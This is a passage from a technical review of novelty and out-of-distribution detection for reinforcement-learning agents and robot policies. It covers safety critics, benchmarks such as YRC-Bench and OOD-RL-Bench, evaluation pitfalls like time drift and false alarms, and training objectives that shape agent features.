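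These results come from imitation learning, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning can also come to rely on an accidental pattern, as the CoinRun agent did. The sequential detector is harder to transfer to reinforcement learning because the demonstrations were separate images, while an agent's consecutive frames depend on each other and its changing policy leads it to new states. Either the dependence between frames or the new states could set off the detector when the environment has not changed. Majumdar suggests feeding the detector observations from a sequence of training environments, but has not tested this.

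### Distractors and cables around a safety critic

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, October 2026) provides more direct evidence. Shithil and Liu used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation and how uncertain that estimate is. If either is too high, a recovery policy takes over.

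Shithil and Liu tested the critic by adding new distractor objects, rearranging cables and changing the layout around the socket, while keeping the task and the definition of a violation the same. The Mahalanobis distance of the critic's features rose from an average of about 1.2 to more than 8.5.

These distances are informative only relative to each other. The critic's last hidden layer has 256 units, and with a covariance fitted to all of them, distances for familiar inputs would normally be around 16, the square root of 256. Shithil and Liu probably reduced or rescaled the features in a way the paper doesn't describe.

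The critic's predictions also got worse under the shift:

| Critic and conditions | Unsafe episodes detected | Safe episodes left alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and uncertainty, ordinary | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| Risk and uncertainty, shifted | 57% | 91% | 74% |
| Risk only, ordinary | 52% | 80% | 66% |
| Risk only, shifted | 54% | 64% | 59% |

The share of unsafe episodes that the full critic missed rose from 18% to 43%, so an alarm about it would have been justified on average. The version that used only risk also became less accurate, but its extra errors were false alarms. The two versions must differ in something besides the uncertainty test, because adding that test at a fixed risk threshold can only add alarms, yet the full critic intervened in fewer safe episodes.

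The results don't show that distance identifies the episodes in which the critic is wrong. Showing this would require comparing distances for correct and incorrect predictions within the shifted conditions. Shithil and Liu also don't report how often the task policy succeeded in those conditions, so an alarm may have been right about the critic even when the policy still worked.

Also, some of these changes probably did affect the task. A rearranged cable can block a path that used to be safe, which changes the best action even if the definition of a violation stays the same. The images also pass through a frozen, general-purpose encoder before they reach the layers trained to predict risk, so some of the response to distractors may come from features not trained for this task.

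### Does embedding shift track lost reward?

A controlled test would alter only a scene's appearance, then measure how far the embedding moves and how much reward the agent loses. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with six algorithms on simulated control tasks and recorded trajectories in the original environment. They then altered the colors in those same frames or replaced the background with video, and measured how much the embeddings and chosen actions changed.

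Their theory explains why the two should be related. Let $\varrho$ be the largest shift in the embedding. If the policy's action moves by at most $L_\pi$ times that shift, and the reward by at most $L_r$ times the change in action, then over steps $0$ to $T$

$$|J_{\text{changed}} - J_{\text{original}}| \le L_r L_\pi\,\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the discounted return. This limits the loss when the embedding barely moves, but a large shift doesn't imply a large loss, because the policy may ignore the direction of the shift.

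The proof also compares rewards at the same states, although an agent that acts differently will reach different ones. If a simulated walker leans slightly too far, it may lose little reward at that step but then fall over, and the bound doesn't cover the fall.

On three of the four tasks, the measurements mostly agreed with the theory. DrQ, which trains on lightly altered images and performs poorly on new backgrounds, generally showed the largest changes in its embeddings and actions. SVEA, which trains on heavily altered images, and PIE-G, which uses an encoder trained on photographs, usually showed smaller changes and are known to perform better on new backgrounds.

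The fourth task, in which the walker only has to stand, did not fit the pattern. With strong color changes and the hardest videos, DrQ's embeddings moved less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions moved more and it lost more reward. With easier videos, DrQ's embeddings and actions both moved less than SVEA's, and it earned 873 points on average, against SVEA's 795. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the change in actions may be the better measure.

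Part of the problem is that raw distances aren't comparable between networks. If we double every activation in an embedding and halve the weights applied to it, the agent behaves the same, but its squared embedding shift is four times as large. A Mahalanobis distance would cancel this difference. Lyu and colleagues show that agents with more stable features tend to cope better, but a detector has to identify which changes harm one particular agent. They didn't compute a novelty score, and they took much of the evidence on lost reward from earlier papers.

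*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly, using two robot policies trained by imitation to grasp objects. The 12 altered conditions included colored light, colored table backgrounds, added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. Apart from the table height, these are mostly changes that don't affect the task, though some of the objects partly hid others. The study compared each policy's success rate in more than 500 real trials with a nearest-neighbor score on the policy's own embeddings.

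Both policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. The researchers therefore set the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary observations scored above it, and predicted that the failure rate in each new condition would equal the share of observations above the threshold. They tested this first on images edited by a generative model, then on real images.

| | Hybrid policy | Standard policy |
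|---|---|---|
| Edited images: rank correlation with success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited images: average error in predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real images: rank correlation with success | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real images: average error in predicted success rate | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The score correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would be little affected by a person or an extra object, do somewhat worse under new lighting or backgrounds, and do much worse at a new table height, where it actually succeeded about 10% of the time. But with only 12 conditions, a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues attribute errors of up to 0.19 to noise in the measured success rates. With 20 trials per condition, that noise would produce an average error of only about 0.09, so it probably doesn't explain all of the error.

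These figures compare whole conditions rather than individual trials. If half the observations in blue light exceed the threshold and half the trials fail, the prediction counts as perfect even if every flagged trial succeeds. The score was also computed from only the first image of each trial, and its threshold would cause far too many false alarms at deployment.

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) provides an indirect test. It used the similarity between training and test embeddings to decide which changes to collect more robot demonstrations for, including changes in texture, lighting, camera position and object position. With 20 extra demonstrations, success averaged 63% over three simulated tasks, compared with 61% when measured success rates guided the choice and 53% when every kind of change got the same number of demonstrations. With 100 extra demonstrations,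 the averages were 67%, 69% and 64%, and on one task embedding similarity did worse than equal allocation. Embedding similarity therefore gives some information about which changes matter, but less reliably than the paper's claim of consistent gains suggests.

### False alarm or early warning?

If a policy gives each action the same probability in every altered frame as in the original, the nuisance change does not affect its performance, and an alarm is a false warning about performance. An engineer can check this before deployment by running pairs of original and altered frames through the policy. If the probabilities differ, the policy is responding to the nuisance or to something that changes with it, though its new choice of action may be just as good.

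During deployment, there is no original frame to compare with. An alarm's usefulness then depends on how often such changes harm the agent. If a detector flags every new background and 20% of them cause failures, the other 80% of flagged backgrounds are harmless.

Policies differ greatly in which task-irrelevant changes reduce their performance. Wibowo and colleagues report that two visual reinforcement learning agents, VRL3 and CURL, lost nearly all their performance on simulated hand tasks when colors changed or a video played in the background, but kept more of it when the camera moved. A third agent, PIE-G, held up comparatively well under harder color and video changes but got much worse under large camera changes.

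Some recent robot policies tolerate changes in lighting. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, success stayed at 90% to 100% across changes in shadow, color temperature and brightness, and new table textures reduced it by less than 5%. Moving the wrist camera reduced success far more. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a real arm in normal and dim light. None gained or lost more than one success in ten. There were too few trials to rule out a large effect on any one policy, but the estimated chance of an average drop of 20 points or more was 2.4%. For policies like these, most novelty alarms triggered by dim light would be false.

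A score that responds to nuisance changes can be useful when the policy is less robust. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst scores for the hybrid policy: blue light, a blue background and a new table height. Further training on these demonstrations raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven. It also raised success by a factor of two to five under other colors of light and background, where they had collected no new data. They did not retrain the policy on as much data from conditions with better scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions.

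One way to reduce false alarms is to define familiar states by performance. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* has a mode that counts a state as familiar only if the agent's reward there is at least as high as an expert's at the same time step. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) take a related approach with failure classifiers that use the internal features of robot policies. They add episodes with irrelevant objects and reworded instructions to the training data, and also use such episodes to set the alarm threshold. They set it from successful episodes only, so harmless variation can raise it.

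The F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds, rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for one policy in simulation and from 0.41 to 0.54 for a version of the same policy on a real robot. However, always predicting failure on the real robot would have scored 0.73. The method also requires the engineer to know which harmless changes to include.

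## Do the agent's own features beat raw observations or a separate encoder?

A detector can score the agent's features, the raw observation, or a compressed version of the observation from a separately trained network. Unless the agent's network has memory, its features depend only on the current observation, so an ideal detector could do at least as well with the raw observation. With a real detector, however, irrelevant variation in an image can hide a small change.

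For example, suppose a CoinRun image consists of 12,288 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the novelty score is the squared distance from the mean. For familiar images, the score averages 12,288 with a standard deviation of about 157. A displaced coin covers 25 pixels and shifts each of their three color values by one standard deviation. This adds 75 to the score on average, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. Suppose also that the embedding has 512 independent activations, and the coin shifts five of them by four standard deviations each. This adds 80 to a score with a standard deviation of about 32, so the AUROC is about 0.95. If the coin shifts none of the activations, the AUROC is 0.5, and the features detect the coin less well than the pixels do.

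### Asking for help in 19 environments

The broadest comparison comes from *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first described in February 2025. It covers three grid worlds from MiniGrid, 11 Procgen games and five CLIPort tasks, in which a robot arm follows written instructions. An agent called the novice trains on small grids, easy levels or a fixed set of objects, and is then tested on larger grids, hard levels or objects with new shapes and colors. At each test step, a detector decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The agent has no contact with the expert during training.

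The benchmark measures reward and charges for help. When the expert acts, the reward for that step is

$$r_t = R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \bar R$$

where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ sets the price. If an expert earns 10 points in 200 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.4$, each expert step costs 0.02 points, so 50 of them cost 1 point. Danesh and colleagues compute the average return at six prices and take the area under the resulting curve.

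The researchers choose a threshold without the test environment by simulating the test on the training tasks. A deliberately weakened copy of the novice stands in for the novice, and the real novice stands in for the expert. This requires a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do in the test. They excluded several environments where the weakened copy was a poor match, so the remaining 19 may favor methods that suit this procedure.

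In the February 2025 version, scores computed from the action logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, especially in Procgen and CLIPort. No method came first in more than three environments. Making requests at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

We can't tell from the logit result whether features beat raw observations, because the logits come from the agent's own network, one layer after the embedding. The Deep SVDD result pools versions with different inputs. The error bars show the spread among these versions, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a newly trained novice.

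### When raw observations helped

Danesh and colleagues did separate the inputs when they used PPO to train another kind of request policy directly on the test environments, with the expert available. Adding raw observations improved these policies in 15 of 19 environments. The gain was smaller in MiniGrid, where the observation is already a compact description of the grid. They conclude that a novice trained only to perform its task does not learn helpful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. The CoinRun reference policies of Trinh and colleagues fit this conclusion, since only the image-based one used the coin.

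However, a request policy trained on the test environments learns from reward which pixels matter, and a novelty detector has no such feedback. The policies given raw observations also trained a convolutional network on the images, while the novice's hidden features came from a frozen network. This extra training may account for some of the advantage of raw observations.

Training on the test environment mattered on one CLIPort task, packing pairs of objects into boxes. A request policy trained there scored 0.83 with only the novice's action probabilities as input. The best method without that training scored 0.73 using the logits from which those probabilities are computed. The action probabilities were the poorest input for a trained policy, but they therefore still contained useful information that simple thresholds didn't capture.

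### Deep SVDD with different inputs

The most direct evidence would come from running a single detector, such as Deep SVDD, on each input in turn. Danesh and colleagues plot these results in their appendix but draw no general conclusion about which input suits Deep SVDD best. They single out one success, on a MiniGrid task where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava. On that task, the version that combined hidden features with action probabilities was among the closest to the policies trained on the test environment.

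duo_ai, a software package for the same kind of novice-and-expert experiment, puts raw images at a disadvantage by flattening each one into a list of numbers before passing it to Deep SVDD. The detector then has no built-in mechanism for treating a coin as the same object when it moves one pixel to the right. The agent's convolutional layers are much better suited to such shifts. If Deep SVDD does worse on images than on features, the reason may be its simple network rather than the content of the images.

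Combining inputs creates another imbalance, because the package joins the flattened image, the hidden features and the action probabilities into one list without rescaling them. For an agent the size of Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the list would contain 12,288 pixel values, 512 activations and nine probabilities, so pixels would make up 96% of it. A combined version could then behave much like the raw-image version even if the features contained a clearer signal.

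The thresholds may also have favored the logit scores. Candidate thresholds for those scores were every tenth percentile of the values in training, while those for Deep SVDD were evenly spaced between the lowest and highest scores. If nearly all familiar scores lay between 0 and 1 but a single odd frame scored 100, eleven evenly spaced thresholds would be 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. A detector that requests help above the threshold would then do so on almost every familiar frame at a threshold of 0, and on almost none at any of the others.

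A more serious problem is that the threshold may be applied backwards. The paper's main text treats a large distance from the center as novel, as Deep SVDD requires. But the appendix describes handing control to the expert when the score is below the threshold, and the duo_ai code does the same. Unless another part of the program reverses the sign of the score, the expert takes over in the most familiar states and the novice keeps control in the least familiar ones. If the benchmark's experiments ran this way, we can learn little about the method or its inputs from Deep SVDD's poor results.

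### A separately trained encoder

An encoder trained separately from the agent can keep information that the agent doesn't need. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses such an encoder to monitor an agent that tunes a simulated particle accelerator. The agent sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. It observes a beam profile, which records the beam's horizontal and vertical sizes and their slopes along the accelerator.

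Their detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. It reduces each profile from 16,000 numbers to three. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of those three numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. If the score is too high, a slower controller takes over and adjusts the magnets by trial and error.

The magnets stayed in place during training. In the test, one magnet moved up to a meter along the beamline, and the beam became uneven and at risk of hitting the pipe wall. Saxena and Scheinker plotted 8,192 familiar profiles and 128 from the drifting accelerator. The drifting profiles left the familiar cluster as the magnet moved. Their distances were roughly 5 to 6 at high drift, compared with 2 to 4 for most familiar profiles. Saxena and Scheinker report no AUROC or false-alarm rate for the detector.

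The separation is uncertain because the plotted values could be distances or squared distances. In a three-dimensional standard Gaussian, about 17% of points have a squared distance above 5 and 11% have one above 6, so an alarm at that level would often be false. Only about one point in 65,000 has an unsquared distance above 5. But unsquared distances in that Gaussian average about 1.6, so if the typical familiar values of 2 to 4 are unsquared, the familiar profiles don't fit the assumed Gaussian.

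The autoencoder and the agent were also trained on different data. Saxena and Scheinker trained the autoencoder on 680,000 profiles, which they generated by randomly varying the magnet strengths around an expert's setting. The agent learned from the profiles it encountered during its own training, so a profile could resemble the autoencoder's training data but not the agent's, or the reverse. Saxena and Scheinker did not compute the same score on the agent's own features, so it is unclear whether the extra network was necessary.

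An autoencoder can miss small objects too. It usually learns by reducing the average reconstruction error, and it can keep that error fairly low without encoding a coin that covers only 25 of an image's 4,096 pixels (0.6%). A moved magnet is easier to detect because it disturbs a large part of the beam profile.

An even simpler encoder needs no training. For a simplified version of Breakout, Mittag and colleagues used fixed random weights to reduce about 1,600 binary pixels to 128 numbers, which they gave to every detector. Such random projections roughly preserve the distances between inputs. They would make a good baseline for an agent's features, because if a trained embedding detects no more than a random projection, the training hasn't improved detection.

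### Detectors that use sequences

An embedding of a single observation can't reveal a change that only shows up over time. Nasvytis and colleagues address this with DEXTER, which treats the observations as time series. It computes statistics for each series and passes them to isolation forests, which score a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest. Suppose a sensor's noise normally has a variance of 1 and is independent from one step to the next. After a fault, the variance is still 1, but successive noise values have a correlation of 0.9. If the fault hasn't changed the agent's behavior, each reading has the same distribution as before, so no single reading reveals the fault. But the variance of the difference between successive noise values falls from 2 to 0.2, which a short window of readings can reveal.

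*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors, including one that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Mittag and colleagues score a transition by the smallest error among many predictions sampled from an ensemble of networks. Such a model can detect a weakened motor even when every state the robot reaches is ordinary, because the robot ends up in the wrong state for the command it received. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor score on a single embedding is computed without the previous state or command, unless the observation includes them.

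Another of the eight detectors, the cumulative sum, collects small deviations until they become noticeable. If $e_t$ is some measure of error, $\nu$ its usual mean and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation, the score is

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Suppose $\nu = 1$ and $k = 0.5$. If a fault raises the error from 1 to 2, the score grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 20 after 40 steps. Without the cumulative sum, an embedding that shifts slightly at every step might never cross a threshold. The cumulative sum is poor at catching brief anomalies, because a one-step error of 6 adds only 4.5 to the score, which then falls once the error returns to 1.

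In the benchmark's LunarLander tests, several detectors identified altered observations and sudden regime changes very accurately. Delayed observations and faults that depend on the agent's actions were still difficult to detect. None of the eight detectors uses policy embeddings, but most of their calculations would also work on a sequence of embeddings. If a sequence detector on raw states beats a score based on a single embedding, the advantage may come from using a sequence rather than from using raw states.

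### How a comparison can mislead

The resemblance between successive states also reduces the evidence in a test. If the correlation between two scores is $\rho^j$ when they are $j$ steps apart, $n$ scores estimate an average about as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, 1,000 steps are worth about 53 independent scores. An analysis that treated all 1,000 as independent would report error bars less than a quarter as wide as they should be.

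A second problem is that scores can drift over normal episodes, as O'Mahoney and Havoutis found. Suppose a score increases by 1 at every step, whether or not anything is wrong. Researchers introduce a fault at step 167 of a 500-step episode, label the later steps as novel and compare them with the earlier ones. Every later score is higher than every earlier one, so the AUROC is 1 even if the fault has no effect.

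Time-matched evaluation removes this artifact by comparing each step with the same step of an unaltered twin episode. In the example above, the two scores always tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Mittag and colleagues describe a detector from *OOD-RL-Bench* that measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under this evaluation because most of its apparent success came from the normal drift of its score.

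Drift could easily distort a comparison between features and raw observations. In the assembly line example, the critic's representation encoded the number of parts left to inspect, so it would change steadily through every episode. A Mahalanobis score on such features might separate early steps from late ones better than a score on the images. Without time-matching, the critic's features would then appear better at detecting any fault introduced late in the episode.

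Even when matched by time, the two episodes may be at different stages of the task. If a fault slows a robot down, it may take 300 steps to reach the point its unaltered twin reached in 200. The detector may then be responding only to the delay. The delay is a real effect of the fault, but detecting it doesn't mean the detector would recognize the faulty motion itself.

A third problem is that results from one trained agent may not hold for another. Two agents trained with different random seeds can play equally well and still have very different features. Suppose the advantage of features over raw observations varies between agents with a standard deviation of 0.05, and between episodes of the same agent with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $P$ agents and $n$ episodes each, the standard error of the average advantage is

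$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{P} + \frac{0.2^2}{Pn}}$$

Testing one agent on 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 0.050, while testing ten agents on 100 episodes each gives 0.017. Running more episodes with the first agent would barely reduce the standard error.

The error bars in the benchmark of Danesh and colleagues measure how much the result depends on the choice of episodes, but not how much it would change if the novice were retrained. The team drew 256 of 1,600 episodes at random, computed the average return, and repeated this 1,000 times. This overstates the effect of the choice of episodes, because the average of 256 episodes varies 2.5 times as much as the average of 1,600.

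### A gain that shrank from 0.09 to 0.010

The November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues shows how much these choices can matter. Their detector, ACTI, trains one model to predict the next state and another to predict the previous one. It compares how well the two models fit each transition, adjusts the result for what is normal at that time step, and averages it over the last 20 steps. They also tested a version that uses the states but not the actions.

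In a pilot with one policy, the researchers compared steps within the same episode, and using the actions appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. In the full study, which used time-matched comparisons and ten independently trained policies in each of six environments, the gain was 0.010, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.011. Because the researchers made both improvements to the test at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. They also compared two kinds of state-based detector, not features with raw observations. Still, a reported advantage of 0.09 for one input over another could be mostly an artifact if it came from a single agent and unmatched time steps.

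Averaging over the last 20 steps improved the AUROC by 0.040 at the middle level of severity, four times the gain from using the actions. The backward model made no significant difference to the AUROC, and the researchers recommend leaving it out. If they had used the 20-step average in only one version, they could easily have credited the gain to the wrong part of the detector. A comparison of embeddings with raw observations needs the same smoothing and calibration for both.

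The researchers also chose the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's results. Otherwise they could have picked, even unintentionally, the level at which their own detector did best. Experiments with images require a similar choice about the strength of noise or blur. Strong noise might be obvious in both the pixels and the embedding, while weak noise might be visible in only one.

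### False alarms over an episode

False alarms add up quickly over long episodes. In four of the six environments used to test ACTI, episodes last 1,000 steps. A 5% false-alarm rate per step then produces an average of 50 false alarms in each familiar episode, however strongly the steps depend on each other. If the steps were independent, the chance of an episode with no false alarms would be

$$0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}$$

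To allow for clustering, we can treat each block of 20 steps as one independent trial. An episode then has 50 trials, and the chance of at least one false alarm is still $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Limiting that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per block, or about 0.005% per step (one in 19,500) if the steps were fully independent.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, 0.958. At a threshold that caught 95% of the novel steps, its false-alarm rate was 12.8%, or about 128 flagged steps in a familiar episode of 1,000. An operator would need a much higher threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses a more cautious threshold for its next-state predictor, the highest error on a held-out set of familiar transitions.

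### Which input suits which change?

The answer depends on the kind of change, and for most kinds the necessary comparison is missing.

| Change | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A displaced coin in CoinRun | Deep SVDD on images and on the agent's features | Features earned more reward, but about the same as random requests |
| Harder levels, larger grids or new objects | Request policies trained on the test environment, with different inputs | Raw observations helped in 15 of 19 environments |
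| Harder levels, larger grids or new objects | Deep SVDD on different inputs | No clear winner, and the direction of the alarm is in doubt |
| A new table color for a robot policy | The same sequential detector on images and on the policy's features | Both reacted strongly |
| A moved accelerator magnet | A separate autoencoder only | No comparison with the agent's features |
| Changed dynamics or faulty actions | Detectors based on states and transitions | No comparison with policy embeddings |

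The agent's features most clearly outperform raw images on CoinRun. The clearest advantage for raw observations comes when a policy can learn from the test environment which details matter. For detecting changes in dynamics, a detector that compares successive states has a strong theoretical advantage over one that scores the pixels or features of a single observation.

A fair comparison would train at least ten agents per environment and record familiar and altered episodes from each with matched random seeds. It could then apply the same nearest-neighbor score to the raw observation, a random projection, a separately trained autoencoder's embedding, the actor's embedding and the critic's embedding. Every version would need the same amount of reference data, the same smoothing and a threshold that allows the same number of false alarms per episode. The altered episodes would need to include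 both nuisance and task-relevant changes.

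## Can features be trained for both control and novelty detection?

The comparisons so far used the agent's features as training left them. A designer can also change the training or give the detector a different input. Both options face the same conflict, because ignoring irrelevant detail helps a policy generalize to new levels, but that detail may be the only evidence that something has changed.

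### A feature that helps the detector and hurts the policy

An example from the assembly line task of Garcin and colleagues illustrates the conflict. Suppose only one training level has three parts, and its triangular part is always defective. An agent that counts the parts can learn to reject the triangle without inspecting it. In a new level with three parts and a good triangle, that agent wrongly rejects the triangle, while an agent that never encodes the count has to inspect it and gets it right. But the count is useful to a novelty detector because it could reveal a line longer than any in training.

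Garcin and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm. Let $I(Z;L)$ be the information that the actor's features carry about which of $|L|$ training levels the agent is in, and suppose expected returns lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. The drop in average return from the training levels to the full range of levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

With 200 levels, the drop can be as large as 23% of the range $D$ if the features identify the level exactly. Halving the information the features carry about the level lowers this limit to 16%.

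The proof doesn't rule out training features for both purposes. It starts with the information the policy carries about the level, then substitutes the information in the features, which is never smaller. Level information in the features therefore does no harm if the action probabilities don't depend on it. For example, the embedding could keep the count of parts while the final layer gives it a weight of zero. The aim, then, is for a change to affect the embedding but not the output. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for this, because if the count predicts reward in training, the final layer will learn to use it.

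Researchers also disagree about which changes a network should ignore. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that some researchers who work on image classifiers think a model should generalize to every change in appearance, so detectors should look only for new kinds of object. The paper disagrees because changes in appearance range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. For agents, Charpentier and colleagues propose that uncertainty should be higher in environments where the agent fails to generalize.

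### What each objective adds to training

An auxiliary objective is an extra term in the training loss that shapes the features. One kind makes the features predict how the environment changes. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, train a small discriminator $q$ that receives two embeddings and an action, and estimates whether the transition really happened. For the false examples, they replace the next state $s'$ with a random one, $\hat s$, or the action $a$ with a random one, $\hat a$. Training maximizes

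$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(s,a,s') + \log(1-q(s,a,\hat s)) + \eta \log(1-q(s,\hat a,s'))\bigr]$$

Without the random actions, the discriminator could recognize real transitions just because successive frames look alike or share a background, since a random next state often comes from a level with a different background. When only the action is false, both frames come from a real transition, so the discriminator has to rely on what the action changed. The last term therefore favors features of things the agent controls, while the middle term may preserve irrelevant detail. Moon and colleagues designed the discriminator to improve learning, but an engineer could also keep it after training to detect changed dynamics, because it compares an action with what happened next.

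Reconstruction adds a decoder $g$ that reproduces the observation $o$ from the embedding $f(o)$, and a penalty $\lVert o - g(f(o))\rVert^2$ on its errors. This works against invariance, because the embedding has to encode the wallpaper well enough for the decoder to reproduce it. The embedding may still omit a small coin, as it may in a separately trained autoencoder.

Other objectives arrange the embeddings by future reward. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, define the distance between two states under the current policy as

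$$U(x,y) = |r_x - r_y| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(x',y')\bigr]$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the expected rewards and the next states $x'$ and $y'$ are independent draws. If one state earns 1 point at every step forever, the other earns nothing and $\gamma = 0.9$, their distance is 10. The loss pushes the following function of the embeddings toward $U$:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + \lVert f(y)\rVert^2}{2} + \beta\,\theta$$

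Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings and $\beta$ is 0.1. The agent minimizes $(1-\alpha)$ times its usual value loss plus $\alpha$ times the MICo loss, with no additional network.

Two states that differ only in wallpaper bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures, so the distance between them equals each state's distance from itself. That self-distance can be greater than zero because it is computed from independent draws. An exact fit would give the two embeddings the same length and direction, so no novelty score computed from them could distinguish the states.

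Data augmentation trains the agent on altered copies of its images. In the method that Raileanu and colleagues proposed in 2021, the actor pays a penalty if its action probabilities differ between an image $o$ and an altered copy $\tilde o$:

$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o)\bigr)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the probabilities match. A similar term can keep the critic's value estimates close to each other. Both terms act on outputs, so the embedding can still move in directions that don't affect the outputs, as the exception in the proof requires. But the penalties don't stop the network from making the two embeddings identical as well.

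### What happened in Procgen

Garcin and colleagues added these objectives, except reconstruction, to the actors of PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG). PPG has a separate phase that also trains the actor's features to predict values. DCPG, a variant from Moon and colleagues, trains the critic less often but on more data.

Dynamics prediction generally raised the actor's information about the action taken between successive embeddings, but lowered the other three measures, which cover the level, the return and the link between successive embeddings. MICo mostly had the opposite effects. Augmentation changed all four measures only slightly.

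Augmentation improved scores on training and new levels for all three algorithms. Dynamics prediction tended to help PPG and DCPG but not PPO, and MICo generally hurt performance. The next table gives the share of available information about the training level that the actor kept.

| Algorithm | No extra objective | Dynamics prediction | MICo | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.3% | 61.3% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
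| PPG | 75.5% | 71.2% | 85.8% | 74.9% |
| DCPG | 76.4% | 69.9% | 74.3% | 76.7% |

The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. PPO is an exception to the pattern for dynamics prediction, because its actor kept more level information with the objective than without it. One possible reason is the discriminator's wallpaper shortcut. Garcin and colleagues instead suggest that the training batches are the reason, since dynamics prediction improved play only in the two algorithms that train on large, varied batches.

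MICo did poorly on Procgen, but Castro and colleagues got consistent improvements across 60 Atari games when they added it to five value-based agents. Those agents trained and played on the same game, so memorizing it would have hurt them less. The algorithms also differed, so it is hard to say what caused the difference in results.

These results measure information within familiar levels and don't test novelty detection. MICo could increase the information features carry about the level by encoding how much reward each level offers, yet the features might still not distinguish a new background from familiar ones. A direct test would compare both AUROC and reward for agents trained with and without each objective.

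A designer could also add the objective to a separate critic, since the deployed policy doesn't need the critic to choose actions. With PPO, adding dynamics prediction to the critic raised the critic's share of action information from 85.6% to 99.1% and cut its share of level information from 88.4% to 77.4%. But during training, the critic's value estimates affect the actor's updates and therefore which observations the agent collects. When Garcin and colleagues added MICo to PPO's critic alone, the policy got worse.

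Improving a critic doesn't necessarily remove the detail that a detector could use. Moon and colleagues found that value networks memorize more as the number of training levels grows, meaning that an update for one state helps less with others. Their method, DCPG, reduced this memorization by delaying the critic's updates. But when Garcin and colleagues measured the share of level information that critics kept, it was almost the same for DCPG (81.7%) and PPG (81.6%).

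### Limiting how far layers squeeze distances

Feature collapse suggests a more direct remedy, which is to build layers that can't map distant inputs to the same place. Spectral normalization rescales a layer's weight matrix whenever it could stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor $c$:

$$W \leftarrow W \cdot \min\Bigl(1, \frac{c}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest stretch the matrix allows. A limit on stretching doesn't prevent squeezing on its own, since a layer that outputs zero for everything satisfies it. The protection comes from residual blocks, which add their input back to their output. If the learned part $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\ell < 1$, then

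$$(1-\ell)\lVert x-y\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+g(x))-(y+g(y))\rVert \;\le\; (1+\ell)\lVert x-y\rVert$$

With $\ell = 0.5$, three blocks in a row keep at least an eighth of the original distance. The guarantee no longer holds if a rectified unit follows the addition or a layer reduces the number of dimensions, as some layer must when a network turns 12,288 pixel values into 512 activations.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested spectral normalization on regression networks rather than agents, using 13 tabular datasets and eight uncertainty methods. They used rank correlation to measure how well the features preserved the ranking of distances between nearby inputs. Spectral normalization raised this correlation by 0.21 on average, while strong weight decay, a more common way to restrain the weights, left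 it unchanged. For the four methods that read uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalization also cut prediction error by more than half and made the uncertainty estimates track the true expected error better. It helped ensembles and dropout preserve distances too, but didn't improve their uncertainty estimates.

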